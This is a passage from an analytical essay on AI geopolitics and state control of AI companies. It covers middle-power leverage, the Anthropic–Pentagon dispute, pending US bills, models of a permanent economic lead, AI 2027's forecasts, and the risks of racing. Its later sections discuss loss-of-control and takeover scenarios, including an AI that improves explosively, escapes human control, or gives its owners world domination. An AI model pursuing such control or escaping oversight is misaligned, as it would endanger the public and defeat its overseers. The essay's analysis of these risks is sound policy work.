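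If the United States refused, these countries would need a credible alternative, and Forethought thinks the only one is to supply China instead. It admits that this is far outside what governments would now consider. It also suggests giving allies the means to destroy American data centers if the United States broke the agreement, which no American government seems likely to accept.

The historical evidence for such bargains is mixed. In 2025, China used rare earths to help get American licenses for jet engines restored within weeks. In 1948, Britain used its uranium stockpile as leverage and got only a narrow exchange of information. Today's middle powers are more like Britain, because many of them rely on the United States for defense. The Dutch also cannot simply redirect EUV machines to China, since the light source comes from San Diego. Middle powers do have leverage, but it is probably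 better suited to winning decent terms of access than to forcing a reluctant American government to share its most sensitive models.

Leicht estimates that building a competing laboratory instead would cost about $500 billion over four years, with the EU, Canada and Australia as the most likely members. Between $275 billion and $300 billion would go to about 3 million advanced chips and the data centers to hold them. Staff would cost $65 billion, and another $80 billion would go to subsidies and payments to keep voters and local industries from turning against the project. The three members have a combined GDP of roughly $25 trillion, so the yearly cost would be about 0.5% of their GDP, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's share of American GDP at the project's peak.

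Getting chips is therefore a bigger obstacle than money, because the project would have to buy them from Nvidia and the American government could forbid the sale. Leicht would have the coalition respond by threatening to withhold EUV machines and other inputs. But Forethought wants to trade that same leverage for access, and a coalition could not easily use it for both. The United States could also offer individual members a better deal to leave. Leicht doubts that governments will ever attempt the project, and he prefers access agreements for now. Large data centers also may not be enough, since xAI and Meta both had enormous ones and neither took the lead.

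The commentary published by RUSI makes a much cheaper proposal. Britain and Canada should concentrate on using AI models close to the best, which it argues are good enough for nearly all uses, from shipbuilding to health care. The two countries would buy AI systems jointly, agree on common standards, test systems together and exchange specialists. This is close to Ding's advice, and it would benefit both countries even if the United States never restricted access again. But the commentary concedes that both have often struggled to turn good research into practical use, and joint purchasing alone will not supply the engineers that Ding considers essential.

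It also assumes that somebody will sell or give them a model close to the best available. Chinese open-weight models offer some insurance, because nobody can switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded. But a British or Canadian ministry might not trust one with sensitive work, and a downloaded model soon falls behind newer ones. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had also discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

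## Companies or governments: who would hold control within a country

In 1942 the American government began paying for the plants that made the atomic bomb, which it owned. Today private companies and their investors pay for the data centers that train AI models. A government can more easily take over a plant it has paid for, as Britain did with Power Jets in 1944. The American government has no such claim on Google's or Microsoft's data centers.

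### Private money and its lenders

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, which would be about $125 billion a year now. By common estimates, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned at the start of 2026 to spend about $650 billion that year on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI. That is about 2% of American GDP, or five times the Manhattan Project's share. Some of the money goes to sites abroad or to ordinary cloud computing, but even half of it would be more than twice the wartime share.

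The companies borrow much of this money. In November 2026, according to Reuters, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's own chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

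A company that can't borrow may be unable to train its next AI model, although lenders can't decide how anyone uses its models. General Groves did not depend on lenders, because his plants did not have to earn anything. If credit became scarce, the weaker AI companies would have to sell themselves to richer ones or ask the government for help. An American government could end up owning an AI company after a financial crisis without having planned to, much as Britain came to own Rolls-Royce.

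### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of a planned takeover in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, shortly after he lost his job as a safety researcher at OpenAI. He expected AI's progress to alarm officials in Washington in about 2026 or 2027, and a government-led project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster in record time.

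Aschenbrenner did not insist on formal nationalization and thought the companies might stay private in name, working with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach nevertheless calls the plan the largest peacetime nationalization of industry in American history. Dubach notes that three pages earlier Aschenbrenner had said he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in technology.

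Aschenbrenner expects governments to take control of AI mainly for military reasons. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that AI far more capable than any human would give its owner a decisive advantage in war, so no government would leave it to a startup. He also thinks China could catch up by stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories and building faster than the United States. He expects industrial mobilization, especially finding 100 gigawatts of power for the largest cluster, to hold countries back more than a lack of chips. For China, at least, chips have so far been the tighter limit.

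Some of what Aschenbrenner predicted has happened. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he expected a single corporate bond sale of many hundreds of billions of dollars. The cloud companies have together reached that scale, though over a year. American agencies now accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, although through distillation rather than by stealing algorithms. But in early December 2026 the leading laboratories were still private companies, and their researchers had not moved to a government site.

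The forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true. In about January 2025, traders on a small prediction market, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, gave it a 35% chance, but that was before most of these events. Aschenbrenner invests in AI, so he stands to gain if others share his view of its importance.

### Why there was no Manhattan Project for electricity

Some critics accept that AI will be essential to military power but deny that a state takeover follows. Every factory that makes tanks or missiles needs electricity, yet private companies developed much of the electricity industry, and the American government is mostly a customer. Much the same is true of steel, explosives and computers. Governments usually protect a military lead by keeping only the last few steps of production secret, so a rival that understands electricity and jet engines still can't build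 a B-2 bomber.

On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception because the government oversees nearly the whole supply chain and is the only buyer. AI is more like electricity if a general model is of little use in war until an army combines it with its own software and secret data. The army could then guard the software and data without controlling the laboratories.

The comparison with electricity is weakest where a model is dangerous without any additions, as GLM-5.3 was when it attacked Firefox. A thief can also steal a finished model by copying its parameters, which isn't possible with a power station. And a government could restrict the whole AI industry by controlling access to advanced chips, whereas electricity has no similar bottleneck.

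The history of computing partly supports both sides. The American military paid for the network that became the internet and was the main early buyer of integrated circuits, but the government did not take over the companies involved.

### Cowen's case against nationalization

In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nationalizing AI companies would defeat its own purpose. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he noted that private companies built the strongest models, even in China, where the state controls much more of the economy. He also noted that top researchers can earn tens of millions of dollars and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. He concluded that a takeover would ruin the companies responsible for the progress and hand the lead to competitors.

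Pay is a serious obstacle to a government-run AI project, but the government could own the project and let a contractor set the salaries. During the Manhattan Project, it owned the plutonium works at Hanford and hired the chemical company DuPont to build and run them. Voters might object to paying a contractor's AI salaries, though, and wartime physicists accepted modest pay partly because they feared a German bomb.

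Cowen also objects on political grounds. In a passage he reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he writes that the biggest risk is that "the government with the most powerful AI systems becomes the bad guy itself", and he cites the Vietnam War as an example of American power doing harm. But keeping the laboratories private would not remove this risk if the government could make them do what it wanted.

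NetChoice, a lobby group for technology companies, opposes even a government stake in AI companies because it expects politics to slow them down. Its opposition is unsurprising, since the companies it represents would lose some of their independence.

### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The Commission proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, which would have kept their laboratories, although the program's name suggests government ones. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, its highest priority, so that suppliers would fill those orders first.

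The closest thing so far to a Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the original. It combines AI with the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data, but does not take over any AI company. Private investment in AI has grown to a share of GDP well above the Manhattan Project's, which weakens the case for public funding. A government might still want such a program to decide what the companies build.

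### Control without ownership

In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to keep foreigners away from two of its models, so the US government evidently had some power over a company it did not own. This seems to be an exception to what the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote that month in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, that nobody was meaningfully regulating the AI races between companies and between superpowers, and that the only constraints were therefore financial and physical. Congress, however, had passed very little AI legislation.

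Part of a government's power over companies comes from being their customer. But the Pentagon lost much of its influence over chipmakers as their civilian sales grew, and AI companies already have many civilian customers.

The government can also compel companies to act in an emergency. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. Congress passed it during the Korean War with physical goods in mind. It is unclear whether the law could make an AI company supply a model without its usual conditions, or retrain one.

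Under U.S. export law, giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. A license requirement could therefore affect whom a laboratory hires as well as whom it sells to.

Classification is less useful against a private laboratory. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons secret no matter who produces it, but no similar law covers AI. On most subjects the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. That generally excludes research that a company does with its own money, unless the company takes on secret government work.

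Finally, officials can ask to approve a model before its release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as, in effect, the Trump administration's current approach, although Congress has not passed a licensing law. A White House body called the SI Force has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies presumably cooperate partly because the government could use its other powers against them.

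### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A 2026 dispute tested several of these powers. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts in detail.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing these terms, because once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic could not see users' requests, alter the model or shut it down.

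That autumn the Department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI made possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Department had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted the contradiction in treating a company as both a threat to national security and essential to it.

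Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The second order threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of a $200 million agreement. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The Pentagon's power over Anthropic therefore came mostly from its power over other companies, which could not afford to lose their military contracts.

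Anthropic also had some leverage. On 4 March, the day it received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk, the under secretary negotiating with it wrote that the two sides were "very close". On 7 April Anthropic announced a project to use its new Mythos model for cyberdefense, and ten days later senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos. Hegseth could threaten to replace Claude because several companies had comparable models, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A company with a clear lead is harder to replace, even if the lead lasts only a few months.

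### Two courts, two answers

Lin suspended the government's measures in March, but the Department remained free to switch to other suppliers (Lin, 2026). In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She found that Hegseth had misused a procurement law that Congress passed to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. She also found that the law did not let him forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

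The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in a case over a separate exclusion under a 2018 law. It found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for regarding the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, the two judges later in the majority suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the exclusion. The third, Karen Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

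The best argument for the Pentagon is that an army can't base its plans on a supplier who may object to how it fights. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, complains that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty when the AI is essential to a mission. Anthropic could not switch off a model already in use, but the military would still depend on the company for the next one. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Department may do, but it does not justify stopping a maker of aircraft parts from using Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails.

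On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

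If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't cut Anthropic off from the rest of the defense industry. Anthropic can refuse to sell its models for uses it objects to, but it can't stop the military from buying a competitor's model for the same purpose.

### Three bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give the government explicit authority over the most advanced models. As Hashim and colleagues explain, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December 2026.

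| | Sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

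The MONITOR Act would largely write the administration's current practice into law. It might restrain officials as well as strengthen them, since a company could presumably challenge a refusal in court more easily if the law specified the grounds for refusal.

The SAFE AI Act would involve the government most deeply in the companies' own work. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published their plans on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. METR recently estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold in those 18 months.

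AI companies are also trying to influence what Congress passes. In October *Politico* published a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

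## Forecasts of when an AI lead becomes permanent

Unlike an atomic bomb or a jet engine, advanced AI might design better versions of itself and build factories. It already speeds up AI research, and if it learned to control robots well enough, it could also build and run factories. Whoever was ahead could then extend the lead while rivals were still copying an earlier model. Some earlier technologies did a little of this, since machine tools make other machine tools and engineers design chips on computers, but neither gave any country a permanent lead.

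The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most extreme result a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to allow "complete world domination". Aschenbrenner expects AI to bring a sudden military lead of this kind. Other forecasters describe slower, economic routes, which are easier to compare with the history of bombs, engines and chips.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. He leaves aside whether other countries would go to war to stop it.

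Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. For example, the American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and would remain eight times as large if both grew at the same rate.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which are in effect more workers, and these would produce more output to spend. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. His equation for this is

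Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 25 and 20, and k is 0.001. At first they grow at 2.5% and 2% a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
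|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 50 | 33 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 36 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 39 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 40, so it can describe a real economy only until growth runs into physical limits. The follower in this example is always ten years behind on the same path and reaches 1,000 in year 49. The ratio grows so large because the ten-year gap covers far more growth as growth speeds up, much as a three-month lag between AI models matters more when progress is faster. If the leader's growth eventually stopped, the follower would catch up ten years later.

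Davidson accepts this last point but thinks the leader could use those years to make its position permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest while far ahead would still have it after others matched its technology.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

One of Davidson's objections to his own argument is that countries trade, so the largest trading bloc should grow fastest, not the largest country. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries producing the other 75% traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

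He thinks the United States could reach that point through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. He presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, since multiplying America's current 25% share by eight would give 200%. But Britain is an awkward precedent, because by common estimates it never produced more than about a tenth of world output. A bloc could more plausibly do so, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

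Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson replies that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would leave each side's share unchanged, and that a leader could withdraw from trade gradually. But the side with more of the bottleneck inputs would probably lose less, as China's bargaining with rare earths in 2025 suggests.

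Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader most convincing. The leader has to make each discovery, while followers can buy its products and take them apart, train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, or hire its staff. He also expects AI to be worth most when companies combine it with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. For example, an American AI system might show German workers how to make advanced robots in an existing German factory. If several American companies competed to sell this help, the factory's owner could keep much of the profit, and the robots would be in Germany.

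Davidson concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only by blocking the spread of its technology. Its government would have to stop companies from making profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to attempt this, by extending today's chip export controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try. He is unsure whether either would succeed.

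A half-successful blockade would probably not make an AI lead permanent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of how long countries could safely pause AI development, considers a follower that needs 12 months to catch up. Halving the rate at which the leader's knowledge reaches the follower adds 2.9 months to that time, while halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity adds 1.3 months.

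The historical cases mostly support Davidson's doubts that a leader could keep its technology from spreading, since the Soviet Union soon had both the bomb and the jet engine. The main exception is the EUV machine, but that blockade covers one machine that is extremely difficult to build and comes from one supplier. The leader in Davidson's scenario would have to block access to most of the new technology in its economy.

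Keeping the bloc together is also a problem. If 51 of 100 equal members could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, so members might refuse to start. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, though the United States and Britain shared one in 1946, when Congress cut Britain off from atomic research.

Davidson considers it less likely, but possible, that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before that monopoly ended. If it started with $1 trillion of equipment that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson originally expected equipment to double about once a year at first. At that pace,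 the company would need almost nine years. He later added that he now finds faster doubling more plausible.

### Sytsma's model

Davidson's leader pulls ahead because its whole economy is larger. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), examines how a lead in AI itself might turn into a much larger economic lead. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. Under this definition, a small but growing lead might count even though a large, shrinking one does not.

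His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them: the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, how much hardware they have to run it, and how much other capital they have. Leaving out the leader's initial head start, three equations describe how the gaps change each year:

change in technology gap = λₓ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ_z × deployment gap − penalty for lack of hardware

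change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λₕ × hardware gap

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close because the follower copies and invests. At λ = −0.15, for example, the gap shrinks by about 15% a year if nothing else affects it. The other letters measure how one gap feeds another. β is how much a bloc learns from using AI, ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and μ is how much extra income goes into hardware. When hardware is scarce, a bloc learns only from the AI it can run, so the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first equation.

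Sytsma works through four cases, depending on whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment responds to productivity:

| | Plenty of hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | The lead grows if learning and wider use reinforce each other strongly enough | The lead grows if income buys hardware, and hardware improves AI, fast enough |
| Slow investment | The same condition applies, but incomes diverge later | The same loop operates, with delays that can also make it unstable |

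A lead can grow in three ways. If λₓ is positive, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap widens by itself, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The other two work even if followers copy the technology and λₓ is negative. In a "development flywheel", using AI improves it and better AI gets more use, so the lead grows when hardware is plentiful and βρ > λₓλ_z. In a "hardware moat", the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use and improve its AI more. When hardware is scarce and investment is fast, the lead grows if βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ).

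In one of Sytsma's examples, the supply of hardware affects whether the lead grows or shrinks. He sets all three λs at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With plenty of hardware, the lead grows because βρ (0.08) is greater than λₓλ_z (0.0225). When hardware is scarce, the lead shrinks because βμ (0.01) is less than the value it is compared with (0.015). Doubling μ to 0.1 changes these two figures to 0.02 and 0.0075, so the lead grows again. A shortage of chips can therefore help the follower, unless the leader spends heavily enough to escape it.

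### How often the lead became decisive

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, simulating 20 years each time and giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. He looked for cases in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two started equal, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio.

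About 51% of runs reached that level. In another 28% the lead was growing but had not reached it, and in 21% the model was tending back toward equality. The table shows what caused the extreme outcomes and how often a strong response by the follower prevented them.

| | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap | Prevented by denial | Prevented by containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an intelligence explosion | 1,942 | 12% | 1% |
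| Without one | 82 | 93% | 19% |

Sytsma's 82 runs in the second row show that economic dominance does not require an intelligence explosion. In 80 of them, the leader won by reinvesting in hardware. The development flywheel alone produced dominance in only two, mainly because a hardware shortage soon limited wider use of AI.

The 51% depends on Sytsma's choice to draw λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is not a forecast of how likely dominance is. With that range, about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Dominance without an intelligence explosion is possible in the model but rare. The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly a guess, since it assumes that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software research would never spread to its rival.

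It also takes longer. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. Some of the fastest runs took three years.

In the runs shown in the table, the follower responded once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's advanced chips and slows its research and hardware construction. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, and strong denial prevented about 25% of the intelligence-explosion outcomes when the follower started early enough. But force also mattered a great deal. Without an intelligence explosion, weak denial at the same fivefold gap worked only 30% of the time.

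A follower can deny the leader only inputs that the follower controls. The United States currently leads in AI and also restricts China's access to chips. China could restrict rare earths. The Netherlands could in principle withhold EUV machines, but the model leaves out third countries. It also assumes that AI can completely replace human labor and that AI's owners can control it.

Samsung ended Japan's long lead in memory chips, an example of a hardware moat, by investing more than its chip income allowed. In Sytsma's model, rivals' investment closes the hardware gap only at a steady rate, so a follower can't suddenly increase its investment as Samsung did. The development flywheel may deserve more weight than his two runs suggest. Makers of airliner engines learn from engines in service, and the same three companies have led since the 1950s, perhaps because nothing like a chip shortage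 interrupted their learning.

### *AI 2027* at the end of 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI could soon outperform people at every task. In its scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to speed up its research, while China tries to catch up with fewer chips. The scenario includes dates and numbers, so readers can already compare some of its assumptions with events.

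| *AI 2027* | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | About 15% in 2025, by Guo and Xu's figures |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About three months behind on general tests, six to seven in cybersecurity |
| In mid-2026 China starts merging its AI research into one national effort | Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others still release competing models |
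| China plans to steal a leading model's weights | American agencies accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation |
| AI makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 3 times in January 2027 | Cotra's range for Anthropic is two to three times |

The estimate of China's compute has held up fairly well. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that China's share of the world's compute will stay at about 12% until the end of 2027, and that each of the two or three largest AI developers will be using 15% to 20% by then. Even if China pooled all its chips, it would then have less compute than one leading American company.

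Theft matters a great deal in the AI 2027 scenario. Chinese intelligence officers believe they may be able to steal the weights of OpenBrain's model only once, so they have to decide whether to act immediately or wait for a better model. AI 2027 places the theft in 2027, after China has fallen behind in software, so it is too early to call that prediction wrong.

Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project makes the theft of an AI model's weights plausible. Stolen weights would be useful much sooner than stolen bomb designs, because a country with enough suitable chips could simply run the model. But the stolen model would become outdated as the leader improved its own, unless the thief could use it to speed up its own research.

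China has stayed closer than the scenario assumed without any known theft of this kind. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* attributes this to Chinese companies' talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation. Anthropic wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to stress the loopholes and distillation. If Anthropic is right, though, cutting off access to American models would widen the gap and give China a stronger reason to steal them.

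AI progress in 2025 was slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the quantities that could be measured advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, counted from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the events it places in December 2027 would happen in about May 2029. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, an independent scorecard from April 2026, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track.

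*AI 2027* looks more accurate on research speed by late 2026, since Cotra's range, based on METR's estimate for Anthropic, is close to what the scenario describes for the turn of the year. The figures are not quite comparable, because METR measures against an earlier period, while the scenario compares research with and without AI help. Still, the acceleration means the 65% pace is unlikely to continue.

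The scenario also assumes that the leader's faster research leaves others behind. OpenAI's progress seems to be speeding up too, and open-weight models remain close to the leading models on general tests. The historical cases suggest that competitors often reach the same idea at about the same time, as they did with the magnetron. The gap could still be wider among unreleased models.

### Whether racing defeats itself

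If an AI lead could become permanent, a government might race to gain it before a rival does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. These reasons assume that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this.

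But then China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. If Chinese spies can copy the work, the American lead disappears, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack. China might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States would then have no need to race. China might also hold back if it could not see how far the project had got, which they consider unlikely for such a large project, or if it thought it had a good chance of winning, which they say would leave no time for safety work.

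The race could be dangerous even without a war. AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it if people lost control of it. The AI would probably have to improve very quickly to gain such an advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Such rapid improvement would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if people kept control of it, the few in charge could use it against their own country's democratic institutions.

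Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks the other is more than one-in-nine likely to hold back.

That result depends on how bad winning would be. If a country that raced alone got 12 points instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the other country did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) leaves this open by assigning separate values to the advantage of winning and the harm of losing control. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government would rationally build superintelligence because it sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes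 ahead, but a 20% chance that China will build the system if it does not. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%, which is why they emphasize verification.

Verification also has to be quick. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to slow down, and finds that the longer rivals take to respond to cheating, the more attractive it becomes, because the cheater can build a larger lead. If AI progress speeds up, cheating for the six months between inspections would give a company a much larger advantage than it would today.

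Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also warn that a race could end in defeat, war or loss of control. They are less sure about war, because governments may not take superintelligence seriously enough to attack over it, and because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. The paper cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. They think a country might still risk an attack if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively.

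The history of the atomic bomb gives limited support to the fear of preventive war. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb project while it alone had atomic weapons, but it had few of them and did not expect the Soviet Union to build a bomb so soon. A government that expected to fall permanently behind within months might act differently.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and argue that American companies and officials have done most to promote the idea of a race. China's draft export controls are a step toward such controls, but the doubt is still reasonable because the United States misjudged the German bomb project and Soviet missiles. However, an American crash program for superintelligence could persuade China to start racing.
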